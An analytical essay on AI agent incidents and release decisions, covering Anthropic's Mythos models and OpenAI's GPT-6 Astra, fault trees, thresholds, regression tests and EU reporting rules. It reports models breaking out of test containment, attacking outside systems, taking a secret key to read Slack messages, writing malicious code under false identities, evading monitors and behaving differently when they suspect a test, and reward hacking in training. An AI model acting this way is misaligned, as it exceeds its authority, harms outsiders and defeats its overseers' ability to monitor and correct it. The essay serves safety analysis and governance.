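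If the top gate is an AND, removing any one of its inputs should have prevented the harm. This clearly holds for the first input in Anthropic's four incidents. Without a connection, the models could not have reached anyone, and Anthropic agrees that isolation would have prevented all four.

The second input also passes, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic replayed the point at which Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, substituting other models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of replays. The situation was the same, so the difference came from the model. However, the replays covered only one step, and a model that declines once might try again later.

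So both were necessary, but they were not independent. The set-up error that connected Anthropic's models to the internet put real systems within reach. It also made the models' instructions false, which gave them a reason to think those systems were simulated. This partly supports the containment view, because the models might have judged better if they had been told the truth.

The AISI incident weakens that excuse, because the model affected outsiders even though its internet access was deliberate. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had not told its models to avoid the internet, and that its researchers were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

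At OpenAI, by contrast, nobody had left a connection open. The software had flaws, but they would have harmed no one if the models had not looked for them and used them. The models' behaviour therefore appears twice in the tree, once in getting out and once in attacking Hugging Face. Calling this a containment failure is correct, but it omits the models' role in defeating the containment.

### Blame

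When two causes are both necessary, the harm can't sensibly be divided between them by percentage, because removing either one would have prevented all of it. For the same reason, neither the connection nor the model can be called "the" cause.

A developer remains responsible when an incident is blamed on its model's judgement, because people made the decisions that shaped that judgement. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it is blocked. The version without that practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable. Anthropic chose that version and now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, because the difference in test results was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs.

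OpenAI similarly found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards during training for probing parts of its environment that it was not meant to touch. Such probing became more common as one training run went on.

Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although its test partner was involved in the misunderstanding. It calls this a "blameless" approach, a common engineering practice meant to get people to report what they did without fear of punishment. This is sensible for finding causes, but it doesn't determine what a company owes the outsiders whose systems its models entered.

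### Repair

Since fixing one input is enough in principle, a developer can start with whichever fix is most reliable. For tests, that is usually the connection. Suppose a developer leaves ten runs connected by mistake, and the model does something severely harmful in 33% of runs, as Mythos 5.1 did in the simulated exercise. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run is

$$1 - (1 - 0.33)^{10} \approx 0.98$$

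With Mythos 5's rate of 82%, the probability of an incident is practically 1. The better model would do less damage overall, but an incident would be almost certain with either. Disconnecting the runs would prevent an incident with either model.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a test is isolated before each evaluation begins, and that its tasks can be solved. It also wants instructions to state limits as orders rather than facts, so that they still apply if, for example, someone has left an internet connection open. It therefore prefers "You should not access the internet" to "You do not have internet access", which would be false in that case.

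Preventing the third input, that nobody stops the model in time, requires barriers that do not share the model's mistakes. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. The monitor had read the model's reasoning and, like the model, wrongly accepted that the environment was simulated. When researchers showed it only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

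OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, before this change, staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless tests, but they can be restarted.

Isolating agents from real systems can work in tests, but it is rarely practical in ordinary use. After the October findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which it can do because a test can use simulated websites. A customer who wants an agent to book a flight has to let it reach the airline. Preventing harm in ordinary use therefore depends on the other two inputs: the model's judgement and someone or something that can stop it.

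## How findings enter release decisions

Once a developer has found a failure path and estimated its risk, someone has to decide whether to release the system anyway. Suppose a company wants to sell the dental practice's agent to other practices, and its testers find that the agent sometimes takes two patients with the same name for one. The company has several options:

| Decision | What the company would do |
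|---|---|
| Release | Sell the agent as it is and accept the risk |
| Release with fewer permissions or added safeguards | Supply it with a read-only key, or require confirmation before each deletion |
| Release to selected users | Offer it only to practices with tested backups |
| Delay | Hold it back until it reliably tells such patients apart |
| Refusal | Never sell it |

A developer can combine these, for example by delaying a system's release and then starting with a few users. Outright refusals to release a system are rarely public. The nearest recent example is "Model 2", an internal Anthropic model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic has no plan to release it.

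A developer can still run a model that it withholds from the public. An unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, during OpenAI's own tests, so no decision about public release could have prevented it. Anthropic and OpenAI have also introduced checks before internal use. In February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before its staff could widely use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block internal use of its GPT-6 Astra models.

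### Thresholds and overall judgements

A fixed threshold is a limit that a developer sets before testing, and crossing it blocks release. For example, the company selling the dental agent might refuse to release any version that deletes the wrong record in more than 1 in 1,000 test jobs. With an overall judgement, the people in charge weigh all the evidence, and no single result decides whether to release.

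A threshold is easier for outsiders to check and harder to argue away when a launch date is close. But it covers only what it measures, so a version that rarely deletes the wrong record would pass a threshold for wrongful deletions even if it often emailed treatment details to the wrong patient. A threshold also needs a test that the model can still fail. Anthropic wrote in April that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of its most concrete tests, which left the company with noisier evidence, such as trends in performance and reports from its own staff.

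Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to require a decision on whether each model needed the protections of a particular "AI Safety Level". The third version, from February 2026, still lists thresholds but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on thresholds, but a model that crosses the highest one can still be released if its safeguards are good enough, which is a matter of judgement.

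### From a failure path to a pass mark

Either approach works better if each finding comes with a test. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for turning an organisation's goals, legal duties and risks into requirements for an agent. Its example is a fictional bank that wants an assistant to explain customers' bills and arrange payments.

One failure path starts with malicious instructions in a bill and ends with an altered payment. The bank's requirement for that path has these parts:

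| Part | In the bank example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The person responsible for security |
| Barrier | The customer approves an exact payee, account, amount and date, and a separate service checks these before paying |
| Test | Change the payee after the customer has approved the payment |
| Pass mark | The system rejects the payment |
| Evidence to keep | Linked records of the proposal, the approval and the completed payment |

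The test applies to the whole system, not just the model. The instructions in the bill might mislead the model completely, but the bank would still pass if the payment service refused the new payee. This pass mark is much easier to meet than a rule that nothing may ever mislead the model.

For each barrier, the bank records whether it is sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The "not yet demonstrated" category is useful because a team can easily mistake having a safeguard for having tested it. The bank's existing payment service is sufficient for its current customers, but nobody has shown that it works with the new assistant. The bank therefore authorises its staff to build and test the assistant, but not to deploy it. If staff close the gaps, the assistant may look up information freely but will need the customer's approval for every payment.

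Cuneo and colleagues write that "critical harm blocks release" for one of the fictional bank's risks, which covers manipulative advice, unequal service and similar harm to customers. This rule applies to the bank, not to every user of the method. Elsewhere, a failed test can lead to a redesign, stronger controls or a narrower task instead. But the bank also lists critical test cases, such as tests for payments to the wrong person, and the assistant must pass all of them. An assistant that handled 995 of 1,000 test payments correctly would fail if the other five went to the wrong people.

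Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. They suggest comparing it with organisations' usual practice on matched cases and counting the requirements missed under each approach. The method also depends on someone having already found the path.

### Regression tests

A regression test recreates the conditions of a past failure to check that it has not come back. Software developers often add one when they fix a bug. For the dental agent, the test could set up a practice with a father and son who share a name and address, then ask the agent to remove duplicates. The agent passes if both patients' records are still there afterwards.

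The company would run this test on every new version, because a change of model, instructions or tools could bring the mistake back. It need not repeat every other test. In Cuneo and colleagues' example, the bank repeats its tests for malicious instructions and privacy when it adds a new source of bills, but it can keep its evidence about payment approvals if the payment route is unchanged.

An ordinary program usually passes or fails the same test every time, but an agent may pass on one run and fail on the next. If the agent confuses the two patients one time in 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and the company would need about 60 independent runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

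OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests for Astra built from jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) that testers had found in earlier rounds. Anthropic starts some scenarios in its automated audits from real sessions in which a model did something destructive.

Anthropic uses such sessions sparingly because they can lead developers to overfit, fixing one situation and little else. The dental agent might learn to keep a father's and son's records separate but still merge those of two cousins. One remedy is to keep some test cases out of training. In a separate set of jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker it had not used to produce training data.

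### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it did this mainly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. This ability could help defenders repair software, but it could also help attackers.

The decision was therefore mainly about what people might do with the model rather than what it might do by mistake. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained. In a separate risk update, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not present these as a reason for limiting access.

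Anthropic also stated that its scaling policy did not require the restriction. It had judged catastrophic risk to be low, so it was being stricter than its written rules. This is to its credit, but it also meant that no rule kept the restriction in place. Anthropic's account of the decision does not specify how good the safeguards would have to be before everyone could use such a model. It later released models of this class to the public with safeguards that block much cybersecurity work, which suggests that the lack of such safeguards had been the obstacle.

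### Claude Fable 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. In the system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", having raised it from "very low" in its August risk report.

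The incidents during cybersecurity tests clearly caused the change in rating, since Anthropic gives them as the reason. Whether the rating affected the release is much less clear, because Anthropic names no rating at which it would have held the model back, either in the description of its risk process or in its alignment update.

Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. That distinction is hard to maintain, because Anthropic had learned that its models had broken into real systems, which was new evidence. The written argument stayed much the same. It concerns catastrophes, so its conclusion could be right even if agents often deleted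 customers' files.

The update for Mythos 5.1 shows how much that argument depends on judgement. The argument includes the claim that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In one test of hidden side tasks, Mythos 5.1 escaped notice in up to 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for Mythos Preview in a similar test, although the newer model faced a stronger monitor. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker, but did not specify what rate would have significantly weakened it.

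The public version's extra safeguards also address a different problem from the one that raised the rating. Anthropic designed them to stop people from misusing the model, but in the incidents the models exceeded their scope on their own. The safeguards might interrupt a model that started hacking unprompted, but they would probably not detect an agent deleting the wrong patient's record.

### GPT-6 Astra

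OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

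OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model, even during development. OpenAI considered two routes to harm: a malicious user, and the model acting without authorisation. Its response combined several kinds of decision:

- Delay. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of these on 28 August.
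- Safeguards. It added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The public version also refuses advanced security work, such as writing a program to prove that a flaw is exploitable.
- Selected users. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions first.

OpenAI began the general release on 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations.

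Cause and effect are clearer here than in the other cases, because OpenAI links the incident to the pause and the Critical rating to the limits on access. It is harder to tell whether the incident or the rating led to the monitor, because the two overlapped. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but the announcement gives no estimate of the remaining risk and no threshold for acceptable risk.

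One of those safeguards, the monitor, is also weaker than it would have been on the previous model. It relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra's less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because it had respected restrictions more often in tests.

Good behaviour can compensate for weaker monitoring only if the two do not fail together. A model that recognised tests and hid its reasoning could behave well in the tests and also evade the monitor. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this, but the possibility makes the two safeguards less independent than they look.

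### The test built from the Hugging Face incident

After that incident, OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark involved, in which a model has to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI then added a honeypot, a tempting target that the model should leave alone, by planting a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, where the model had no authority to look. A model that cannot solve its assigned problem can therefore still get a flag by attacking the equipment.

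OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and *Path to Astra* gives 56%. OpenAI does not explain why the launch figure is lower, but Astra's rate is zero in all three documents. Both models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, so Sol's rate does not describe the product customers used.

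OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, but it did not design any training tasks to match this test. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that what it learned from those penalties carried over to an unfamiliar situation. The result doesn't show which change was responsible, because OpenAI had also changed the training data and the way it graded answers.

OpenAI presents the result as support for releasing Astra, but the documents also do not state what rate would have stopped the release. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-5.6 even after tests on coding tasks found it more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

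Astra also improved in OpenAI's broader tests, though not always by as much:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tries to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Seriously misbehaves in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

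The last row comes from replaying 54,218 real tasks from OpenAI's own staff with simulated tools. Astra received 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol, but it was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

The largest improvement was in the test modelled on the incident, and the smallest was in the one closest to everyday work. Training may have fixed familiar failures better than unfamiliar ones. Or rare mistakes may just be harder to reduce, since Sol's rate in the last row was already very low.

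### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Anthropic lists the code among the rules that its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

The code's safety chapter, as published in July 2025, combines thresholds with judgement. For each systemic risk, a developer normally defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a margin for error. It may continue developing, supplying or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards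 or restricting or withdrawing the model. The code does not set the tiers, so each developer writes and justifies its own.

Developers must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
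| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Updates follow at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution.

The deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Even if the code had covered that tip, the deadline would have started only after that discovery. The code asks developers to look for incidents, but a short deadline does little to speed up reporting if nobody reads the logs.

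### Can developers judge their own evidence?

A company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding it safe. The company also chooses the tests, sets the pass marks, interprets the results and writes the system card. Readers can check the company's reasoning but usually cannot repeat the tests.

Outsiders now do some of the testing, and developers publish unfavourable results. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a finding by the UK's AISI that the model attacked external software projects in simulated exercises. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes another kind of check, in which a Norwegian research centre compared several developers' system cards to see how transparent and verifiable they were.

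But the testers depend on the developer for time and access. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days with Astra. The model showed so many signs of suspecting a test that Apollo did not consider its low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. The evaluator METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR said its work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

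Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to overlook or hide a problem, but the developer still decides whether to release a system. That could change only if somebody outside the company had the power to block a release and enough access to know when to use it.

### Moving the threshold

A developer that writes its own threshold can also rewrite it when a model gets close. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is a recent example. In April, it applied to a model that could "significantly help" certain groups make such weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold on a very literal reading, and wrote that it would probably revise the wording to match what it had meant. By September, the threshold applied to a model that could replace the scarce experts such a project would need, and Anthropic judged that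 Mythos 5.1 could not.

Anthropic's defence is reasonable but incomplete. It announced the problem openly. A threshold that nearly every model crosses is useless for telling them apart, and keeping a badly worded rule just because it came first would not make anyone safer.

Still, the new wording was easier to satisfy, and Anthropic proposed the change after seeing a model's results. A better practice would be to judge the current model by both the old and the new wording and publish both results. Readers could then see whether the model passed because it was safer or because the rule had changed. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical counts in favour of thresholds, since it brought delays and restrictions that the company could have avoided by reading its own definition more narrowly.

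### Will the next incident look like the last?

Astra's perfect score on the honeypot test might mean only that it avoids one kind of temptation. The test plants two services in unusually hard hacking exercises, and OpenAI acknowledges that a rate of zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

AISI's results justify the concern. Its test was also a difficult hacking exercise, but it was based on different incidents, in which models had attacked open-source software projects. The internet appeared to be connected by accident, and the instructions didn't mention it. Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It wrote malicious code and invented false identities to persuade developers to accept the code. Everything was simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so the rate could be lower in a real setting.

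A developer that had run only the honeypot test would have expected a rate near zero. A regression test can show that a known path is closed, but finding new paths takes people who are free to design different tests. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, out-of-scope runs fell to 2 in 500. Stating the limits clearly when setting up an agent is an easy safeguard, though an incomplete one.

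### Permissions the developer never sees

A developer decides whether to release a single model, but its customers connect that model to thousands of different systems. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same model can power a read-only assistant or an agent that changes a company's records, and that testing the model alone cannot justify either use. PocketOS lost its database through a token and a backup arrangement that Anthropic could not have examined before releasing the model.

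Developers can send some safeguards out with the model. By default, OpenAI gives Astra a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy's effect in the workplace tests depended on the model and the type of harm:

| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
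| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy helped Sol a great deal. For Astra, it reduced unauthorised transactions but made no real difference to leaks, perhaps because an agent does not ask when it fails to recognise information as private. A company that builds its own agent on the model may also leave the policy out.

The company deploying an agent must therefore make its own release decision. Cuneo and colleagues say it should answer three separate questions: whether tests show that the barriers work, whether law and policy permit the use, and who accepts the remaining risk. The dental practice could have answered the first question in an afternoon by trying to delete a test patient's record with the agent's key and then trying to restore it from the backup.
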